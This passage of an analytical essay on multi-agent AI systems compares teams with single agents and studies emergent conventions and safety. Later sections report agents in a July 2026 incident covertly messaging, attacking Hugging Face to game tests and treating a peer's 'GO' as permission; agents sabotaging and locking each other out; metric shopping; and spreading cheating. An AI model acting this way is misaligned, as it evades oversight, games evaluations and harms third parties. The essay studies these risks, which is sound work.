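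One agent with four times the budget might not have done as well, because a model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. Each helper has its own window and passes on only the important findings, so a team can use more material than would fit in a single agent's window.

Dividing the work was difficult. Early versions started 50 helpers for simple questions. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without further detail, one helper investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent had to give each helper a clear objective, boundaries and a format for its report. Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend on each other's progress, which includes most programming.

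### One agent and a team on the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of computation. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total number of tokens. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team.

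In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their results without comparing them. In a debating team, the agents discussed the problem as equals until they agreed. In a coordinated team, one agent divided up the work and checked the others' results. The table shows the average success rate on five of the sets.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Debating team | Coordinated team |
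|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

On the sixth set, which involved typing commands to operate a computer, the single agent scored 34%, independent teams did about as well, and coordinated teams scored 28%. A fourth type of team, which combined a coordinator with direct discussion, needed about six times as many rounds of reasoning as a single agent and did no better overall. Across all the tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

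Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and the regulations, a second the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. The Minecraft tasks can't be divided this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Their messages used up tokens that a single agent would have used for planning.

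Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed on more than about 45% of the tasks in a set. This finding held up best under the study's own statistical checks, but it isn't a strict rule. Debating teams did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded on 63% of the office tasks. A team's advantage on any particular task may therefore be temporary. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the strongest in the study, and a single agent can now do many tasks that once seemed to need a team.

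Equal token budgets make the comparison fair, but they can put teams at a disadvantage. Each attempt used an average of only 4,800 tokens, a few pages of text, and the members of a team had to share them. Anthropic tested nearly the opposite case with its research system, where a team could use as many tokens as it found useful. On web research, the best type of team gained 9% with an equal budget, while Anthropic's team gained 90% with a much larger one. The models and questions differed, but the contrast supports Anthropic's view that most of its gain came from extra computation.

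### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports the most striking figures in favour of teams. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and they could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The swarm found 266 flaws, while independent agents assigned to particular sections of the code found 21.

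The swarm therefore found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but this exaggerates the benefit of working together because the swarm also used more tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million). Per million tokens, the swarm found about 9.9 flaws and the independent agents found 3.2, so the swarm found about three times as many for the same number of tokens.

Anthropic also told the independent agents to search each project's core code but let the swarm search anywhere, and about half of the swarm's finds were outside the core. The swarm found roughly five flaws in core code per million tokens, and on that measure Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable. Some of those tokens went to searching outside the core, so the swarm may still have been somewhat more efficient.

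The swarm's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look. Its members also specialised in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future. But the experiment didn't include a group of agents that could search anywhere but didn't talk to one another, so we can't tell from it how much the forum helped. The model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

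Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The swarm therefore missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, even though it found many more in total. A company that wanted to find as many flaws as possible would benefit from using both methods.

### Building one thing together

When agents search for flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't make the search harder for the others, but on a large software project one programmer's change can break another's work. To see how agents handle this, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 of them to build a browser-based fantasy game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code.

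The games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuitable for people, had baffling controls, and were very hard to learn. It made little difference whether Anthropic let the agents organise themselves, told them which teams to form, or appointed one of them chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

The swarms did differ in how they worked. When programmers share a project, each one proposes changes and someone merges them into the main version. With 80 agents, swarms running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Swarms running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because their agents had stopped working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and left the other agents' files alone.

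Only Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, both shared files and merged most of its changes. Dividing a project into separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, and human programmers do it too. But it limits what a team can build, because someone still has to make the pieces work as one game. A high rate of merged changes is therefore weak evidence of good teamwork.

### Facts scattered across a group

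Psychologists use a "hidden profile" to test whether a group discusses more than what everyone already knows. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know about the first candidate's three strengths. The second candidate has four strengths, but each person knows about a different one. Everyone starts out preferring the first candidate, by three strengths to one, and the group will choose correctly only if its members share what they know.

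Anthropic gave groups of four agents similar decisions about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials for each model. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85% of trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. Those groups did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, because the facts their members had in common pointed to the wrong answer and they often failed to correct it in discussion.

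The Mythos 5 groups succeeded by the usual definition of collective intelligence, because the facts available to any one member favoured the wrong option. But the agent with all the facts did better than any group. If one agent can see all the relevant information, dividing it among four can only make the decision harder.

Telling agents to trust one another more wouldn't solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and the older models often failed to discount the liar. A good team member has to distinguish a lone dissenter who should be taken seriously from a lone source who shouldn't be believed. Reputations, courts and peer review help people do this, but agents mostly have no equivalent.

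### Two million agents without a common task

Every participant in these experiments had a reason to take part. MoltBook, the social platform for AI agents, has far more members but gives them no common task. Li and colleagues tested whether collective intelligence had arisen there anyway by having their own agents pose as ordinary members and post problems.

The hardest test used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Anyone on the platform could have answered, but 98.4% of the posts received no comments. The discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that commonly power the platform's agents, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

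Easier tasks went little better:

- **Combining facts:** Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply from other agents. Twelve replies attempted a solution, and 11 of those were correct.
- **Counting:** They started 50 threads in which each agent only had to post the next number in a sequence. Thirty-five got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies elsewhere continued the sequence correctly.

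The arithmetic results suggest that the agents could usually combine information when they tried, but rarely tried. Li and colleagues conclude that a large population isn't enough to produce collective intelligence, which seems right. But most people on social media wouldn't stop to answer an exam question either, and comparing the platform with a single model mostly compares agents that hadn't been asked to answer with a model that had.

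Li and colleagues also looked at the 35 exam questions that did attract comments. The discussions solved three of them (8.6%), while GPT-5.2 alone solved five (14.3%) in one run and three in another. With so few questions, these scores are less informative than the comments themselves, about three quarters of which were superficial or irrelevant. When they removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as hints, three models did better, five did worse and one stayed the same.

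### What a group remembers

Even a team with a common task can lose what it learns. The AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, began with four agents working together for two hours a day. It now has 27, which work eight hours a day on goals such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty. Kozobarich (2026) describes following the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

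After every 40 actions, an agent in the Village writes down what it wants to remember, and it summarises these notes when they get too long. Its conclusions are often kept without the doubts behind them. An agent might record that it has checked a document thoroughly when it only checked part of it. Later it reads the note and treats the matter as settled. Other agents may then repeat the mistake in their own documents and base decisions on it.

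To compensate for this weakness, the agents write many handover notes, guides for newcomers and lists of lessons learned, but they mostly don't read them. Kozobarich found that they didn't direct new agents to the guides and kept rediscovering lessons they had already written down. Being able to search the Village's history didn't solve the problem. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which written records made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and built on them.

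Agents can pass on what they learn on the job only through notes like these. The Village has no single agent working on the same goals, so we can't tell whether the group does better than one agent would. But it does show that a permanent written record, which human societies took thousands of years to develop, isn't enough to give a group of agents a cumulative culture.

### A discovery in 949 sessions

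In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a large team of agents had made a discovery in biology. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. The agents created new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside the enzymes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

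One report described a new enzyme system, whose function is still unknown, in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a long series of repeated DNA, similar to the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. An agent noticed the pattern while reading the raw DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argue that ordinary software misses such patterns because it sorts data by features that somebody chose in advance. Human experts can spot unexpected features but can't read billions of sequences.

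Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on the same system at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the finding matched the team's work. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

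If Mestre is right about the guidance, some of the credit belongs to the people who chose where to look. Either way, the case is better evidence for scale than for teamwork. A single agent noticed the crucial pattern, and the other sessions made it more likely that some agent would read the right stretch of DNA. The sessions averaged about 227,000 tokens each, so the whole search would have been far too long for one agent to hold in context, but most of it consisted of separate tasks that needed little discussion.

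### How much depends on a coordinator?

A team adds ability, not just computation, when it does better than a single agent given the same amount of computation. By that standard, the clearest success is financial analysis in the Google study. Anthropic's research system and the biology search are intermediate cases. They needed a lot of computation, but one agent couldn't easily have used it all because the material was too large for its context window.

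Adding agents to a team eventually stops helping. When Kim, Gu and colleagues varied team size from one to nine, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and coordinated teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. The biology search could use hundreds of sessions because most of its agents had little need to consult one another.

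Having someone check the work seems to matter more than having a coordinator. In the Google study, coordinated teams did slightly better than debating teams on financial analysis and software, and slightly worse on web research, office tasks and planning. Independent teams, in which nobody checked anything, did worst on all five. From the agents' transcripts, the researchers also estimated that errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in coordinated ones, but these figures measure the extra work that errors caused. Failed tasks increased by only about 10% to 30%.

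When Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in coordinated teams for web research, teams with a weak coordinator and strong helpers did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak helpers. This held for models from all three companies, but only on that set of tasks. Mixed coordinated teams didn't generally do better than those made up entirely of strong models.

The successful teams had more unity than a market or a city's food supply. People had given all the members the same goal, and usually a way to check results. The teams resemble a project group within a company more than Hayek's spontaneous order. MoltBook is much closer to an ecosystem of agents, and it produced almost no collective intelligence when Li and colleagues tested it. But it lacked the prices and contracts that give people in a real economy a reason to respond to one another, so its failure is weak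 evidence of what a market of AI agents could achieve.

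## What happens when AI agents organise themselves?

In these tests, people gave the teams that did well a goal and usually a structure. But groups of AI agents have also developed conventions, rules and a division of labour that nobody planned. Researchers have produced simple cases in the laboratory, and a much larger one surprised OpenAI in July 2026.

### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether AI agents would form a convention without being asked to. It used the naming game, which Baronchelli and others had already tried with people. Two agents, picked at random from a group of 24, each choose a name from a list of ten letters. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Another random pair then plays. Each agent remembers its last five games and is told to earn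 as many points as it can, but it isn't told that it belongs to a group.

Two agents that pick at random from ten names match one time in ten, so at first each loses an average of 35 points a game. But an agent that succeeds with a name nearly always repeats it, and one that fails usually switches to its partner's, so a name with a small lead tends to spread. With all four models in the study, the groups came to agree on a single name, mostly within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

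Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. Some models preferred certain letters from the start, but groups also showed biases that their members had not shown alone. When Llama 3.1 agents had only two letters, Q and M, an agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time. By its third game, an agent chose M 56.3% of the time, and M was more likely to win.

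The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With M and Q swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. So individual agents did have the bias, but a tester who looked only at their first choices would miss it.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models responded to every possible memory, then used the results to simulate groups of different sizes choosing between pairs of words. Some groups reversed their members' individual preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Chance also mattered less as groups grew. For one pair of words, the favoured word's share of wins among GPT-4o agents rose from 63% to 100%.

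*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a result like this is not a norm, because a norm could have turned out differently. Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, but a large enough group of these agents will pick the same word every time, if it agrees at all. The game also directly rewards matching, so it can't show where AI agents' norms come from in general.

The agents may also be repeating what they have read rather than forming a convention. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) points out that the naming game is well known, so models may have learned its usual result in training. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the biases differ from model to model, which is hard to explain by memory alone.

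*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that agents could agree quickly without much negotiation if they all saw the names in the same order, because they tended to favour the same ones. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, groups running seven of the eight models still agreed, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Groups running the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the beginning, so their agents probably had to coordinate.

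A minority of agents can overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had settled on one name and introduced agents that always used another. Depending on the model and the name, the share of these agents needed to make the rest switch ranged from 2% (1 agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24), which is no longer a minority. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

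The committed agents' positions matter as well as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks in which agents interact only with their neighbours. In the most uneven network of 10,000 agents, the typical threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. About 300 well-placed agents could therefore have the same effect as 1,600 randomly placed ones.

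### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of very difficult cybersecurity tests. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their general aim was to get passing marks on tests that many of them had found impossible.

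These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

The group began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. About ten hours after the first request, a new agent arrived with the same task as the first agent and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research.

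The newcomer decided that too many of the other agents were duplicating work and began to hand out assignments, though nobody had put it in charge. It sent hundreds, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy". There were chains of command, but most assignments came from somewhere else, and many agents chose a project that looked useful.

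### Rules and customs

The agents soon needed rules for the things they shared. An agent could post HOLD or STOP to make others wait, or VETO to block a proposal, and some shared files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. In one case, such a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how a teammate had handled a similar situation, then announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

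Other agents followed the form of a rule but defeated its purpose. One invited vetoes of a riskier plan, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead because none had arrived.

Some customs spread by imitation. As the board became crowded, an agent created a personal mailbox and asked others to use it, but none did. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea, and this time others adopted it. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures, which let others check who had sent a message. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

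These customs are better evidence of self-organisation than the naming game is, because nobody rewarded the agents for matching. But the agents had already learned about teams, vetoes and signatures from human writing, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the habit of contacting one another came from training that allowed agents to work together.

### Risking a task for the group

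Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the test of whichever agent ran them, so the coordinator told some agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent noted that its "gut" was against going ahead, but decided that "continuity and fairness" required it.

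The volunteers often gave up less than this suggests. Many were close to the end of their budget or believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One agent with a very large budget left also agreed, but it reckoned its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its test seemed too great.

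Still, self-interest doesn't explain everything. Several agents arranged to send back information after they had finished, even though an agent that is about to stop running can't benefit from what others learn later. If agents helped only because they expected to deal with each other again, these agents would have had no reason to make the effort. Most agents just shared what they found. Wijk and colleagues noticed no clear free-riding, and only a few cases of trade, in which one agent offered help in return for the same help.

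### How the attack spread, and where cooperation failed

After one agent made a breakthrough early on 11 July, hundreds of others left what they were doing to join the attack on Hugging Face. New coordinators appeared and divided the work into "lanes", so the attack was not mainly the first coordinator's project. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board took part.

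Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It classified 97 as wanting information about how their tests were scored, 25 as having an assignment or following a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. More agents therefore seem to have joined because of a problem they had in common than because of orders or loyalty.

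Agents could also lead one another to drop their objections. According to OpenAI, one agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission.

A few agents refused to join because they thought the attack was unethical. When one proposed emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to warn a human.

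The agents also did not always cooperate well. One complained that a group was blocking a shared queue and had ignored its requests to pause. Another found that someone had overwritten its team's work despite a HOLD. OpenAI describes the agents collectively as an "ecosystem" and "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

Wijk and colleagues are cautious about how much they know. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident. They say that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. They couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

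It is also unclear how much the coordination achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that no single agent could have, but it did not achieve its main aim in the period they studied. OpenAI adds that the agents had misunderstood how it would score the tests, so none of this effort improved their test results.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Most of the July agents had similar problems, so a discovery by one could help many others. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which the agents had conflicting tasks. It told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials for each model it tested.

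All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. They stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts, and disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's. In many trials one agent won by locking the others out, and in other trials all but one gave up.

Some groups worked out that they were following different orders and agreed to a truce. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. How often this happened depended strongly on the model:

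- **Claude Mythos 5:** 98% of trials ended in a truce.
- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview:** most trials reached some kind of settlement within two hours.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:** most trials ended by force or without any settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 overstates how peaceful it was. In some trials with both Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better, and can use force sooner.

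In several trials, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language gave the fastest program. In one, the agent working in Rust proposed the contest because it expected to win. It looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The other two agents lost and handed over the program.

This resembles Ngo's coalitions, whose members bargain over how to make decisions rather than over each one. It also illustrates Critch's warning that bargaining rewards dishonesty. The two losers abandoned their orders under a deal that the people who gave those orders had never agreed to.

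### One agent or a society?

The table applies the four tests of unity to the three cases.

| | Naming game | July incident | Incompatible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | No, but every agent gains by matching | Largely, though each agent also had its own test | No, since only one order could succeed |
| Shared beliefs | Only about which name to use | Many, including a false one about the scoring | Few, until the agents explained their orders |
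| Central direction | None | Some, from several coordinators that others could ignore | None, though some groups agreed on a contest |
| Giving up own interest for the whole | No | Sometimes, often at a low cost | Only in truces and contests, where agents gave up their orders |

The July group comes closest to a unified agent. About 95% of its members were instances of a single internal OpenAI model. They often understood one another's terse messages immediately, perhaps because they had the same training and similar tasks. A new instance could take over an old one's research from a file of notes, and hundreds of instances could change direction within hours. An observer could have predicted much of this by treating the group as a single thing with a goal, which is List's test for a group agent.

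But a society of near-identical members facing the same problem would behave in much the same way. Copies of a model often make the same choice without any leader. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. If one July agent thought the attack was worth joining, most of the others were likely to think so too.

The incompatible-orders experiment helps separate the two explanations, because the agents were copies of one model but had conflicting tasks. If being copies were enough to make them one agent, they would not have locked one another out. The comparison is imperfect, since the models came from different companies and OpenAI's may have learned to collaborate more readily. Even so, it suggests that the July group's unity depended heavily on having a common problem.

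Copies of a model can also disagree when they have the same instructions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems and were told not to cheat. One found a way to cheat, and the method spread within half an hour. 14% of the agents used it, 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed.

The July agents' cooperation also looks more like that of a society. They had to persuade one another, wait for replies, appeal to precedent and check signatures. A unified agent would need to do much less of this, because its parts would already act on the same goals and beliefs. Unlike the two hands in Kulveit's toothpick fight, a July agent often learned what another was doing only by reading the board.

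The society reading therefore fits the evidence better, although for a few days the group may also have been a loose group agent, a little like a company with several rival managers. The agents were willing to help even after they had nothing left to gain, which is the best evidence for something more unified. This could reflect a goal that all the instances shared, or just a habit of helping learned in training.

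Nobody knows whether the group would have held together if its members' interests had diverged. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The attack soon faded. The group had earlier replaced one leading coordinator with others, but this time it had also lost many ordinary members.

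## Would many agents be safer than one?

The July group kept working after it lost a leading coordinator, because others took over. The same resilience would be useful in a hospital that relied on many AI agents, but it also makes a harmful group harder to stop. Much of the disagreement about whether many agents would be safer than one comes from people who consider only one of these situations.

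### What numbers protect against

An AI system that controlled nearly everything would be a single point of failure. If it had a wrong goal, or a thief gained control of it, nothing else would be strong enough to put things right. If there are many systems, the others can carry on when one fails, and its rivals have a reason to expose its faults. An agent with a narrow task also needs fewer permissions. One that can only read invoices may misread them, but it can't send money to the wrong account. Small failures at different times also give people a chance to learn. If a new kind of agent ruins one company's accounts, other companies can switch theirs off before the same thing happens to them.

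Tomašev and colleagues also argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. The reasoning inside a large model is opaque, but agents that trade with one another can leave records, and people can write rules for how they trade. This may make the trading easier to govern, but each agent is still an opaque model.

More agents also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing an AI that causes a catastrophe by itself. With 20 such developers and independent risks, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Having more agents reduces the risk when several must fail together to cause harm, as when a fault has to get past every inspector, but increases it when one failure is enough, as it might be if an agent helped someone release a dangerous virus.

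The best case for a single agent is that its makers would have only one system to get right, and once it worked, it could stop anyone from building a worse one. But they might get only one attempt, and competition from rivals might rush them before they finished.

### Five checkers

Suppose five AI systems inspect a piece of software for faults, and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all five miss a given fault with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

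Now suppose that one fault in twenty is invisible to all five, perhaps because nothing like it appeared in their training data. If each checker still misses 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the faults that it is able to see. The chance that all five miss a fault is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05

| Checkers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed if one in twenty is invisible to all |
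|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Out of a million faults, the independent checkers would miss about 10 and the others about 50,000. Among the others, a second checker nearly halves the number of missed faults, but the next three add almost nothing. A different kind of checker that could see half of the hidden faults would help more than a hundred extra copies.

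Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound software, and any one can block a release, five independent checkers will block 41% of sound software. A company will then be tempted to overrule them.

Language models seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten possible answers, pairs drawn from 349 models gave the same wrong answer in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

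Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, so the true overlap may be somewhat smaller.

Kim, Garg and colleagues used a simulated job market to measure agreement between AI models without needing correct answers. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so human recruiters might have rejected them too. But if one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may also underrate them.

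The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company. This is a problem for any plan to have AI systems check one another.

### When every agent has the same idea

Similar agents also act alike. In August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a computer system that could handle only a limited number of requests. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that repeatedly asked for a place, up to 30 times a second. Asking more often makes sense for one agent, but it jams the system when every agent does it. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

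In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, the agents chose the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment. Agents also made similar choices when nothing was at stake. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in separate runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told each agent in another experiment to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler, which translates computer code, or a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned one another.

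Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It also suggests a shared forum could help them agree on rules, such as how often to ask for a place. Different histories should help, but the study of correlated errors suggests that different models will add less variety than one might hope.

Similarity between agents makes repairs easier. A developer who corrects a fault in one model corrects it for every new instance, while 20 different models might need 20 repairs. A company that runs copies of one model is more exposed to an undiscovered fault, but can respond faster once somebody finds it.

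### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

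In a driving experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. Afterwards, they failed in 31. The models shared the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each followed a good rule, but the two rules conflicted. Variety can protect a group from shared errors, but it can also make its members worse at working together.

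Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing aims that clash with other people's. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent knows that a car is faulty, and the buyer's agent can't trust its description |
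| Network effects | Small errors spread and build up as agents pass information along |
| Selection pressures | People keep the agents that win, which may favour aggression or deceit |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions, so a small change grows |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't back down from a threat |
| Emergent agency | The group gains an ability or goal that no member has |
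| Multi-agent security | An attacker uses one agent to reach many others |

Hammond and colleagues measured one of the network effects by having GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. It could answer about 96% of factual questions from the early versions, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Emergent agency can also arise in ordinary ways. For example, someone planning a cyberattack could give each step to a different model, so that no single step reveals enough of the plan to trigger a refusal.

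The taxonomy shows that testing each agent separately is not enough, because even perfectly obedient agents can fight if they obey people who are enemies. It doesn't show that many agents are more dangerous than one. It gives little information about how likely each failure is, and Hammond and colleagues say that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of having many agents, such as robustness and a wider spread of power. Some of the failures could also occur among the instances of a single model.

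### Would the checkers collude?

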